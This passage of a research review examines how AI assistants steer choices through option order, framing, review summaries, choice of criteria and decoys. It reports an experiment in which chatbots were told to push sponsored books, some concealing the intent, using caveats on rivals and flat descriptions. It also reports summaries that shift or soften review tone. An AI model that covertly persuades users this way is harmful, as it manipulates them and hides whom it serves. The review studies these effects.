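An assistant's answer is usually much shorter than a page of search results. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked the gaze and mouse movements of people reading AI answers, one at a time or two side by side. On average, people paid most attention to the early part of an answer, but the pattern depended heavily on length. They reached the end of a short answer quickly and then went back over it. In a longer one, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved on slowly. So if a brief answer lists three plans, people probably read all of them, and a plan's position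 hardly affects whether it is read. If an answer spent four paragraphs on each of five plans, people would read the later plans less.

Trust bias may well be stronger in chat. Google's ordinary results were ranked without a stated reason, but an assistant often gives one, such as that the first plan is the best overall or has the widest coverage, and the reader then has less cause to read on. To find out what the order adds in such answers, an experiment has to vary the order and the recommendation separately. When the assistant gives no reason, a reader may still take a plain list for a ranking. But a model that favours the first card, as one did in the hotel audit by Baig and colleagues, may only be repeating the order of its search results.

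Evidence from real chat users suggests that the order of options has a small effect. *From Prompt to Purchase*, by Michael Iannelli and Alan Ai, matched people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their later web browsing. When an assistant recommended a brand the user had shown no recent interest in, 7.2% of users searched for it on Google within a week, compared with 2.9% in matched earlier weeks. The study found no reliable difference between brands mentioned early in an answer and those mentioned late.

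The flat result is stronger evidence than the lack of randomization may suggest. An assistant presumably tends to put the most suitable brand first, so suitability and position would both favour the early brands, and a flat result suggests that neither did much. But the study measured Google searches rather than choices, and someone who reads "Garmin, Coros, or Polar" may look up all three and still buy the one that came first. The two researchers also work for Scrunch AI, which reports on how AI answers influence shoppers. The company doesn't disclose the size of its panel, so outsiders can't easily tell how large a difference the study might have missed.

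Their later paper, *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), followed people to the product pages of twenty large retailers. Within a day of an answer that named a specific product, 2.07% of users visited its page, compared with 0.02% in earlier weeks. It made no detectable difference whether the answer named one product or several. The paper didn't test order either, but on visits that followed a recommendation, shoppers viewed two or more products 31% of the time, slightly more often than on their other visits. Comparing products at the store gives people a chance to undo the effect of a list.

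What is missing is an experiment that randomizes the order in chat answers and counts which plan people actually take.

### When order matters least

Position effects should be smallest in short lists. When people read every option, position can affect their choice only through trust and the habit of stopping early.

Clear differences between the options also reduce the effect of position. In Germany, half of the first clicks went to the best result even when it was at the bottom of the page. In the Cornell table, the first result got 83% of the clicks when the two were equally relevant and 63% when the second was better. Position therefore matters most when the options are close, and one might conclude that it does users little harm, since a person who can't tell which of two plans is better loses nothing by taking the first.

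The order of phone plans in a list doesn't matter to a user if the plans are equally good for that person. Often they only look equal because the person doesn't know what to check. Two plans with the same price and data allowance may have very different coverage in the user's village. Even when the plans are equally good for the user, the order matters to sellers, because a plan that comes first in a million answers gets most of the undecided customers.

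High stakes should also weaken position effects, though this argument rests more on reasoning than evidence. People with a lot to lose are harder to satisfy. In the example of a reader who takes the first acceptable plan, suppose the chance that each plan is acceptable falls from 30% to 5%. Among readers who choose a plan, the shares choosing the first, second and third then change from 46%, 32% and 22% to 35%, 33% and 32%. Order hardly matters at 5% because readers reject most of the plans they see and keep going.

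None of the experiments on people described here varied the stakes, and Pan's students did worse with a bad ranking even though they examined it more closely. People who want to choose well may also lack the knowledge to do so. Someone who asks an assistant which of three blood pressure drugs to ask their doctor about has good reason to read carefully, but may have little to judge by except the order and wording of the options.

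## Wording, tone and length of description

After an assistant has picked three phone plans and put them in order, it can still describe them in different ways. It can call Plan A's 50 GB of data generous or limited. It can mention the plan's patchy rural coverage or leave it out. It can also spend a paragraph on Plan A and a single line on each of the others.

Framing, strictly speaking, means describing the same facts in different words so that they seem better or worse. Leaving out the patchy coverage goes further because it gives the user fewer facts. Most experiments on AI answers mix framing with omission, so they are hard to compare with older psychology research on framing.

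### The same facts in different words

In a classic demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting an imagined outbreak of a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

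| Group | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 people | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| 155 people | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% |

In both rows the certain option leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead, and the gambles are also identical. The wording shifts choices by 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 40 to 60.

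Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and that each further life counts for less than the one before. Suppose saving *x* lives has a felt value of √*x*, and losing *x* lives has a felt value of −√*x*. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 / 3 = 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. If the wording makes them count deaths instead, 400 certain deaths feel like −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like −16.3, so they prefer the gamble.

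One objection is that the two wordings don't convey quite the same facts. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. Readers may also treat the choice of words as a clue to the speaker's opinion. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90% survive the operation, rather than that 10% die, probably thinks the operation is worth having, and it is reasonable for the patient to infer this. The same inference is riskier with an AI assistant, which may have used the phrase because it was the most common one in its training text.

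Attribute framing, which describes a single feature of one product in positive or negative terms, is the most common form in shopping. In a 1988 experiment by the marketing researchers Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth, people rated minced beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" rather than "25% fat". The gap shrank once they had tasted the meat. An assistant can likewise write that Plan A covers 97% of the population or that it misses 3%. Users can work out one figure from the other if they think to, but they can't test the coverage at home until they have signed up.

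Attempts to change behaviour through wording usually have smaller effects than the one in the disease problem, and they had no average effect in Maier and colleagues' corrected nudge data. But wording may matter more in an AI answer. A government letter usually describes one course of action, while an assistant describes every option in its answer, including the rivals of the one it favours. It can also change which facts it mentions, as well as the words.

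### What AI summaries do to reviews

Many shops now show an AI summary above their customer reviews. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often such summaries change the tone of the original text. Six models summarized Amazon product reviews and news interviews, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, classed each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. They counted a change of framing whenever the two labels differed, which happened in 26% of cases, averaged over the models.

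The individual models' results work out to about 22% for product reviews and 30% for interviews. All six models are small or old by 2026 standards, and the only one from OpenAI was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Some of the 22% is probably measurement error. When Alessa and colleagues checked 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, the labels would differ in about 15% of cases even if every summary were faithful. Three of the six models scored close to that on product reviews, between 14.5% and 16%. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a summary resembles its source, so mislabelling should produce differences in fewer than 15% of cases. Still, the figure of about one summary in four is better read as an upper estimate.

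*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, breaks down these changes by direction for four models. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, at 6% to 7% of summaries for three models and 21% for Microsoft's small Phi-3. Only about 4% of all summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Most Amazon reviews are positive, so there are more of them to tone down, and the share of bad reviews that a model makes positive could be well above 4%. Even so, these figures don't support the claim in ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* that the models lean positive.

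One example in the paper shows how hard it is to call a change of tone an error. A customer wrote that a Samsung tablet was fun and useful for the price, but complained about storage, connection problems and battery life, and ended up returning it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary kept the complaints and the return but only a little of the praise. GPT-4o-mini classed the review as neutral and the summary as negative, so this counts as a change of framing. But the customer's decision to return the tablet suggests a negative verdict, which the summary arguably conveys better than the neutral label on the review does.

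An anonymous peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' study argued that all summarizing involves choices of emphasis and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. The researchers replied that a summary of a review should keep the writer's judgement, and that nobody could pay people to write summaries on the scale at which shops use AI. The reply is reasonable for a shop deciding whether its summaries are good enough, but it leaves open whether an AI summary steers shoppers more than one written by a careful person would.

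Alessa and colleagues had 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. According to ScienceBlog, participants chose between two manufacturers for each type of product. After reading a summary, they said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% after reading an original review, and they were willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product.

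The 32-point gap is an estimate of the effect of a badly distorted AI summary, not a typical one. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers picked examples with extreme changes of framing, all of which turned a neutral or negative review positive. People are naturally keener to buy a headlamp described as excellent than one described as mediocre. If 4% of summaries are this distorted and each raises purchases by 32 points, the average gain over all summaries is about 1.3 points. Summaries that remove praise from good reviews would reduce it further.

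The published abstract incorrectly describes the result as 32% more likely to purchase. An increase from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms. If the two conditions were similar in size, the reported chi-squared value of 78 implies roughly 660 answers, or more than nine from each of the 70 participants. The test treats these answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

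Summaries of many reviews may differ from summaries of one. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities with the 96,630 customer reviews from the preceding year. It scored the tone of each text from −1 to 1 with VADER, a program that counts positive and negative words. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was wider for hotels with few reviews and widest, up to about 0.45, for low-rated hotels, where a traveller most needs to hear about the problems.

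Part of this gap may come from how VADER calculates its scores. It adds up a text's positive and negative words and converts the total *x* into a score with the formula *x* / √(*x*² + 15), which pushes most clearly positive texts close to 1. Suppose a hotel has nine enthusiastic reviews with a total of 12 each and one angry review with a total of −8. They score 0.95 and −0.90, for an average of 0.77. A summary that gave the complaint a tenth of the space would have a total of 10 and a score of 0.93, well above the reviews' average, without having softened the complaint.

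The same arithmetic predicts a bigger gap for hotels with mixed reviews. With six enthusiastic reviews and four angry ones, the average falls to 0.21 while the summary still scores 0.72. When all the reviews are enthusiastic, the gap disappears. Quan and Shen find this pattern, with the gap peaking at around 2.5 to 3 stars and falling towards zero at 5, and they interpret it as softening of negative feedback. Some softening may happen, since companies train models to be agreeable. A better test would be to count how many complaints in the reviews reach the summary. Another would be to ask travellers to choose hotels using either the reviews or the summaries, since Quan and Shen measured only the text.

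### The Princeton ebook experiment

In the San Diego study, the model's change in tone was unintended. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests deliberate changes. Its two experiments at Princeton had 2,012 participants, all Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average, and expected to receive it.

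A random draw made one in five of the books on display "sponsored". Because the draw ignored quality and taste, a sponsored book was no better or worse on average than the others, and people ignoring sponsorship altogether would pick one about 20% of the time. About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop:

- **Search placement.** A search page listed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top.
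- **Chat placement.** A chatbot showed five books in a row that the user could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, and all five had their neutral catalogue descriptions.
- **Chat persuasion.** The layout was the same, but the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade the user to take the sponsored book.
- **Labelled persuasion.** The chatbot had the same instruction, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label.
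- **Concealed persuasion.** The instruction was to persuade the user subtly and hide the intention.

In the four chat versions, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a model from OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), DeepSeek (v3.2) or Alibaba (Qwen3 235B). They found no significant differences between these models within any version.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing |
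|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 pp |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 pp |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 pp |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 pp |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 pp |

The experiment in the chat-placement row comes closest to a randomized test of order in a chat answer. A randomly chosen book placed first of five got 26.8% of the choices, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This is a position effect of about 7 points, but the experiment had no chat group that saw the books in random order.

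The sponsored book also came first in chat persuasion, so the further 34.4 points came from what the model wrote. That effect is far larger than the 1.4-point average in the government nudge trials, even though the sponsored books were chosen at random and so suited readers no better, on average, than the others. An advertiser who promoted books to the readers most likely to enjoy them might have a larger effect.

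The participants' situation probably made them easier to persuade than ordinary shoppers. They had to choose a book, paid nothing for it and had agreed not to look for information elsewhere on the web. All five books on display matched their request. A person spending their own money on a laptop would have more reason, and more ways, to check what the chatbot wrote.

### Labels and detection

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and the "Sponsored" label, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that labels have no effect, because the confidence interval runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and the researchers had planned the sample to detect effects of about 10 points. They also recruited participants for the unlabelled version in January 2026 and for the labelled version in February, so random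 assignment doesn't fully protect the comparison. Even a 15-point reduction would have undone less than half of the increase from persuasion. The result matters for advertising rules, which often rely on such labels.

Models sometimes presented the sponsorship label as a sign that a book was good or relevant. Otherwise they wrote much as they did without the label.

Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. Under chat persuasion, 22.3% reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored, which gives a mean detection score of 17.9%. More than three in four participants didn't notice the promotion, but those who did usually knew which book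 it was for.

The score of 35.1% in the labelled version is harder to interpret. These participants had read a warning and been shown the labels, yet 60% of them reported no bias. Some may have overlooked the labels. Others may have seen them but not regarded open promotion as bias, since adverts are normal in online shops. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noted the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

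When the chatbot hid its intention to persuade, fewer participants reported bias and fewer chose a sponsored book. The share who reported bias fell to 14.6%, not significantly different from the 10.7% under chat placement, where the chatbot had no instruction to persuade. The share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, still 13.8 percentage points above chat placement. A company that wanted to steer customers without complaints would have to give up some sales, but it would still have a sizeable effect on what customers chose.

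### Whether people wanted the books

Salvi and colleagues tested whether persuaded customers would regret their choice when something better came along by offering each participant a dollar in place of the chosen book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models genuinely convinced people, reasoning that those who had merely gone along with a chatbot would have taken the dollar.

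The test suggests that the persuaded participants valued their books about as much as the others did. But most people in every version preferred one dollar to a book that cost several dollars, so few cared much which book they had. The sponsored books were also as good as the rest on average. Someone steered from one suitable novel to another loses little, and this experiment can't show what would happen if the promoted option were worse.

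Afterwards, the researchers told participants which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping the book barely changed for search placement and fell by about 5 points in each version with persuasion. Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, but it looks larger as a share of the people who had kept their book. After chat persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept it, or one in six, switched to the dollar, while five people switched from the dollar to the book. After search placement, about one in thirteen switched to the dollar. The drop was as large in the labelled version, even though those participants had known about the promotion while choosing.

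### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' techniques into eleven strategies, six for making a book attractive and five for making it unattractive. Three language models then labelled every description, and a strategy counted only when all three agreed. The researchers measured unequal treatment as the share of sponsored books described with a strategy minus the share of other books described with it.

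| Strategy | Chat persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Linking the book to the user's stated tastes | +65 pp | +33 pp |
| Attaching caveats or warnings | −55 pp | −38 pp |
| Giving a flat, minimal description | −42 pp | −8 pp |
| Extra words per description | +67 | +29 |

Positive values mean the models showed a behaviour more for sponsored books, and negative values mean they showed it more for rival books. Under chat persuasion, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often for sponsored books. Outright falsehoods in favour of a sponsored book were rare, at 3 points, so a fact-checker would have found little to object to in most of these conversations.

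To see which strategies went with success, Salvi and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of an instruction into parts that pass through measured behaviour and a part that doesn't. They fitted

*Y* = α + Σ β*ₖ*Δ*ₖ* + (terms for the version of the shop and the model) + error.

*Y* is 1 if the participant chose a sponsored book and 0 if not. Δ*ₖ* measures how unequally strategy *k* was used in that conversation, and positive values favour the sponsored book. β*ₖ* is the difference in the chance of choosing a sponsored book between a conversation with completely one-sided use of the strategy and one with equal use. β*ₖ* was largest for caveats about the rivals, at 20.9 percentage points, followed by flat descriptions of the rivals at 18.9 and links to the user's tastes at 11.8. Praise had no significant association with choosing a sponsored book.

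Multiplying each β*ₖ* by the change in that strategy under the instruction gives the strategy's contribution to the lost persuasion. Telling the models to hide their intention reduced the imbalance in flat descriptions from 42 points to 8. Full use of this strategy corresponds to 18.9 points of persuasion, so the 34-point drop corresponds to a loss of 0.34 × 18.9 = 6.4 points. All eleven strategies together account for 11.8 of the 20.5 points between open and concealed persuasion. Together with measures of length and style, they account for over 90% of the gap, and length contributes the most among those measures.

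The models were randomly assigned their instructions, so the instructions did cause them to write differently. But random assignment doesn't show that the wording changed users' choices, because within a conversation the model chose its strategies in response to the user. Someone who writes "surprise me" may be easy to persuade and may also prompt the model to write a longer pitch for the first book and a short line on the rest. Flat descriptions of the other books would then be associated with successful persuasion without causing it. Salvi and colleagues accept this and call the coefficients associations.

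The analysis couldn't measure the effect of praise well, because the models praised sponsored books in nearly every conversation, leaving hardly any without praise to compare. Praise could account for a large part of the 34 points despite its weak result. The human coders also didn't agree well on flat descriptions, the strategy with the second-largest coefficient. To measure these effects, an experimenter would have to write the descriptions in advance and randomly add or remove the caveats, praise and extra sentences.

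If the associations are causal, they help explain why so few participants noticed anything. People expect a seller to praise its own product and may discount the praise, but a caveat about a rival looks honest. A user who reads that Plan B is "decent, though some customers find the app confusing" would have to look up Plan A's app to see whether it gets the same complaint.

### Capacity and ordinary behaviour

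The persuading models in the Princeton experiment were told to persuade, so the 61.2% shows how strongly a current model can steer a reader's choice when its operator wants it to. Neither that figure nor the chat-placement version shows how much an assistant steers a user who asks an ordinary question, because in the chat-placement version the chatbot used the catalogue's descriptions, while an ordinary assistant writes its own.

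An assistant can treat options unequally even without being instructed to. It may write more about a famous brand because it has more information about it, and it may attach a caveat to a lesser-known product because it has less evidence. Caveats can be useful, and some are safety warnings, but they steer readers unfairly when the answer omits a comparable drawback of the favoured option. An outsider can check for this by listing each option's known drawbacks and counting how many the answer mentions. None of the studies described here ran this check on everyday answers and then measured what people chose.

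## The criteria an assistant uses to compare options

An assistant can describe every phone plan fairly and still steer the user by its choice of criteria. In a comparison table, it must choose the columns before filling in any figures. It makes the same choice in prose, where a paragraph that compares three plans only on price and data leaves out coverage.

### How one column changes the winner

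The standard model of a choice with several criteria is a weighted sum. Each option has a score on each criterion, each criterion has a weight for how much it matters, and the value of option *j* is

V(*j*) = Σ *wₖ* × *sⱼₖ*,

where *sⱼₖ* is the option's score on criterion *k*, *wₖ* is the weight on that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the three phone plans have these scores out of 10, with higher scores always better for the customer.

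| | Price | Data | Coverage | Contract length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Plan B | 7 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Plan C | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

A user who gives equal weight to every column in the answer would value the plans as follows.

| Columns in the answer | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, data | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | A |
| Price, data, coverage | 6.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 | B |
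| Price, data, coverage, contract length | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.5 | C |

Each added criterion puts a different plan first, although the facts about the plans stay the same. Leaving out a criterion has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

Equal weights are also an assumption. In the answer with three columns, suppose price has weight *w* and data and coverage split the rest equally. Plan A scores 10*w* + 4.5(1 − *w*) and Plan B scores 7*w* + 8(1 − *w*), so Plan A scores higher only if *w* is above about 54%. Some users care that much about price, but a table makes every column look equally important.

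The choice of columns matters when the plans involve trade-offs, as they usually do, because a plan that is best on everything wins with any weights. A weighted score also lets a low price make up for poor coverage, but someone with no signal at home wouldn't accept that plan at any price. Leaving out the coverage column therefore harms that person more than the difference in scores would indicate.

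### Why some criteria count for more

People give more weight to the criterion they consider more important when they choose between options than when they work out a trade-off. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic demonstrated this prominence effect in 1988 with two road safety programmes, one expected to leave 500 casualties at a cost of $55 million and the other 570 casualties at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose took the safer programme, which implies that they valued each casualty avoided at $614,000 or more. Other participants saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Only about 4% of their answers implied a preference for the safer programme. One explanation is that people look for a reason when they choose, and the more important criterion provides one. An assistant that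 asks which option a user would like is therefore likely to get a different answer from one that asks how much extra the user would pay for better coverage.

A criterion also has to mean something to the reader. In Christopher Hsee's 1996 experiment, people imagined buying a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both were willing to pay an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. Among people who saw only one, the averages were $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but most can judge a torn cover. Hsee used the term "evaluability" for how easily an attribute can be judged on its own. A plan's coverage figure is also hard to judge on its own, so if the assistant names only one plan, a user may judge it mostly on price.

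Missing information can also affect how much weight users give each criterion. Kyle Murray and Gerald Häubl, in a chapter of *Online Consumer Psychology* (Haugtvedt, Machleit and Yalch, 2005), describe research by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson on incomplete product information. Shoppers gave more weight to criteria on which every product had a value, then interpreted the gaps in ways that supported the product they already favoured. If an assistant finds the data allowance of all three plans but the coverage of only two, users will probably give coverage less weight, even though it has a column in the table.

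In salience theory, developed by the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, people overweight the criterion on which an option differs most, in proportion, from the average of the options they are comparing. One version measures this difference as the gap between the option's value and the average, divided by their sum. For example, one phone plan might offer 30 GB for £20 a month and another 20 GB for £10. For the more expensive plan, the score is 5/35 = 0.14 for price and 5/55 = 0.09 for data, so price stands out and the cheaper plan gains. Adding the same £40 handset to both plans lowers the price score to 5/115 = 0.04 and leaves the data score at 0.09. Data then stands out and the more expensive plan gains, although it still costs £10 more. Whether an assistant quotes the price with or without the handset could therefore affect which plan people choose.

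The purpose of a purchase can also change how much weight each criterion gets. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) predicts that language models choosing between standard and premium products, such as jam, will accept a higher price for better quality when the purchase is presented as a pleasure rather than something practical.

Online reviews also affect how much weight shoppers give each product feature. Liu and Karahanna (2017), in *Effects of Online Product Reviews on Attribute Preference Construction*, ran two randomized experiments and a simulated shopping study. Shoppers' priorities depended more on how reviews discussed the features, such as how much reviewers disagreed about each one, than on how relevant the features were to the shoppers' own situation.

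### The tent shop

The closest experiment to an assistant that picks the criteria is a laboratory study of an online shop for backpacking tents, which Häubl and Murray published in 2003 and describe again in the 2005 chapter. Every participant used a recommendation agent, a program that asks shoppers what matters to them and ranks the products accordingly. The agent asked one group how important weight and warranty were, and the other group how important durability and fly fabric were. It then ranked all the tents on only the two criteria it had asked about, though shoppers could still look at every tent.

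Most participants chose a tent that was better on the criteria the agent had asked about. In a version of the shop where lighter tents were less durable, the vast majority did. The effect disappeared in another version, where lighter tents were also more durable.

After the shopping task, participants chose between pairs of tents without the agent. Häubl and Murray report that people whose preferences the agent had affected had a 48% greater preference for the criteria it had asked about. The chapter doesn't give the number of participants or the scale behind that percentage, so it is hard to tell how large or precise the effect is.

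The later choices are the most important evidence on whether the agent changed what people cared about. During the shopping task, the best tents on the two criteria were at the top of the list, so their position alone could explain the result. The pairs that participants chose between afterward had no such ranking. But participants who had just bought a light tent, for example, may have kept choosing light tents to be consistent. The preference lasted after participants stopped using the agent, but the study doesn't show whether it would have lasted a month.

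Häubl and Murray consider three mechanisms:

- **Priming.** A question about weight brings weight to mind. In an experiment by Naomi Mandel and Eric Johnson, shoppers who had seen a web page with pennies in the background preferred cheaper sofas than those who had seen clouds, which suggested comfort.
- **Format.** People mostly use information in the form in which they get it. In a 1977 study by Edward Russo, a list of products sorted by unit price made unit price matter more to shoppers.
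- **Inference.** Shoppers assume that the agent asks about a feature because the feature is important, much as they would with a knowledgeable salesperson.

They favour inference because they think the other two can't explain why the effect vanished when lighter tents were also more durable. But under the weighted-sum model, a shift in the importance given to each criterion wouldn't change choices in that case, whatever caused the shift. If one tent is best on both criteria, a shopper who cares about weight and a shopper who cares about durability will both buy it.

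Participants told that the agent's criteria were important to other shoppers spent 63 seconds looking through the shop, compared with 82 seconds for those told the criteria were arbitrary and 84 seconds for those told they were unimportant. This suggests that people respond to the reason given for a criterion, at least in how long they search.

Designers of such agents have ordinary reasons to use only some criteria. Products have too many features to ask about, and numerical features that every product shares are easier to use. This would favour price and data over customer service in a table of phone plans. A designer may also want to play down a criterion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* describes recommendation tools on the Amazon and General Motors sites as acting for the seller as well as the buyer.

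More recent evidence on chatbots suggests that some effects fade quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who discussed dilemmas with a language model prioritized personal values over social ones more than before, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the scale. When they repeated the exercise without the model, their answers no longer differed reliably from the baseline. General values may well be harder to shift than the importance people give to a tent's fly fabric, which few have a settled opinion about.

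### Decoys and an AI helper

Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can change how people weigh the criteria. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated this decoy effect in 1982. A decoy is clearly worse than one option, the target, but not clearly worse than the others, and adding it makes more people choose the target. This wouldn't happen if people's weights were fixed, because an extra option could then only take customers from the others.

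In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as the British government's nudge unit, tested whether an AI helper would protect people from decoys. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes the experiment, in which 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States imagined subscribing to a magazine. They could choose online access for $59 or print plus online access for $125. Half also saw a decoy, print alone for $125.

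BIT randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first had no AI, and the second could click to chat with a helper that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the third, "Shown LLM", the task included the helper's advice. In the fourth, the helper asked reflective questions instead of giving answers. The table shows the share of participants who chose the $59 option, calculated from BIT's regression.

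| Group | Without decoy | With decoy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 68% | −10 pp |
| Click for AI | 83% | 65% | −18 pp |
| Shown LLM | 85% | 55% | −30 pp |
| Reflective AI | 81% | 64% | −17 pp |

BIT concluded that there was no decoy effect without AI, contrary to earlier studies. Although the cheap option's share fell by 10 points (first row), the target's share didn't rise. Some people must have chosen the decoy instead, which offered less than the target for the same price, perhaps because they read carelessly. The fall therefore overstates how much the decoy steered people towards the target, at least in this group.

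In the Shown LLM group, the fall was 20 points larger than without AI, the opposite of what BIT had predicted. BIT says it doesn't know exactly why, but its own trials of the helper suggest a possible cause. With two options, the helper sometimes warned that the $125 price was an anchor meant to influence the reader, which pushed people towards the cheap option. BIT considers this warning a misuse of the concept of anchoring. With three options, the helper correctly identified the decoy and explained that the decoy pushes people towards the target, but still called the target the most logical choice.

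The regression fits this account. About 7 of the 20 points come from the higher share choosing the cheap option when there was no decoy, and 13 from the lower share choosing it when there was one. The helper seems to have changed its main criterion from price when there were two options to what $125 would buy when there were three.

Drop-outs weaken the result. Of those who started, 94% of the group without AI finished, but only 70% of the Shown LLM group did, where the helper's answers took up to ten seconds to appear. Across the experiment, those who finished were younger, richer and less likely to have a job than those who left. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, accounting for the missing people could shrink the differences substantially or even reverse them. The report also describes the Shown LLM group in two different ways, as seeing advice by default and as having to send the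 helper a message before answering.

The helper did reduce other biases in the same experiment. One question was whether people would stick with a hotel meeting room they had already paid for when a better one was free. A large non-refundable payment raised the share who stuck with the hotel by 29 percentage points without AI and by 16 in the Shown LLM group. The helper could apply one clear principle to that question, which was to ignore money already spent, but it had no such principle for weighing online access against print.

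BIT later gave everyone a similar choice between gym memberships, without AI. The size of the decoy effect didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the helper seems to have changed the choice people made with its help but not how they approached the next one.

### What assistants weigh when the user doesn't say

A traveller who asks for a hotel under $400 has set a limit but hasn't said how much a better rating is worth. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, measured how 28 language models make such trade-offs. He gave them 3,600 choices between two or three hotels, using 179 real hotels in New York, and described each hotel by ten features such as price, star rating, review score and neighbourhood. For each language model, he then estimated the weights in a weighted-sum model that best explained its choices, using a formula that converts the difference in value between two hotels into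 the probability of choosing the first.

Five small models mostly chose whichever hotel was listed first and had no usable weights. For the others, the table shows how much extra per night one more point on a ten-point review scale is worth under each model's weights, when the room costs about $250. The amounts varied widely.

| Model | Implied value of one review point |
|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $68 |
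| GPT-5.4 | $107 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $500 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,071 |

The last figure is a ratio of two weights, not a sum that a traveller would pay, and it is large because price has little effect on Phi-4 Mini's choices. Kireyev also found that the dollar amounts depend on the format of the question, though the ranking of the models stays the same. The effect on bookings is easier to interpret. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393.

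An operator who replaces GPT-5.4 with the Nano version to save money would also switch from an assistant that prefers cheap rooms to one that will pay much more for good reviews. Users couldn't tell that the priorities had changed, since both assistants would present their choice as the best match. Among the models that reacted to the options, more capable ones weighted the criteria more consistently, but capability didn't predict whether they leaned towards price or quality.

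*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) measured how much each factor contributed to the way models ranked products in 14,395 trials. Rating, price and reviews together explained 82.4% of the variation, position in the list 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These percentages depend on how much the researchers varied each factor. If all the ratings had been close to 4.5, they would have explained much less. Rating and price also came first in the hotel audit by Baig and colleagues, which is reassuring.

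In all these experiments, though, the researchers supplied the criteria and the models only weighed them. There is much less evidence on which criteria assistants raise by themselves. A trade article, Search Engine Land's *LLM nudges*, reports that 45% of the follow-up suggestions at the end of assistants' answers concern budgets and deals (48% elsewhere in the same article), and that a small share concern technical specifications. It gives no sample size or method, so it is at most a hint that assistants tend to suggest price as the next topic.

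### Asking for other criteria

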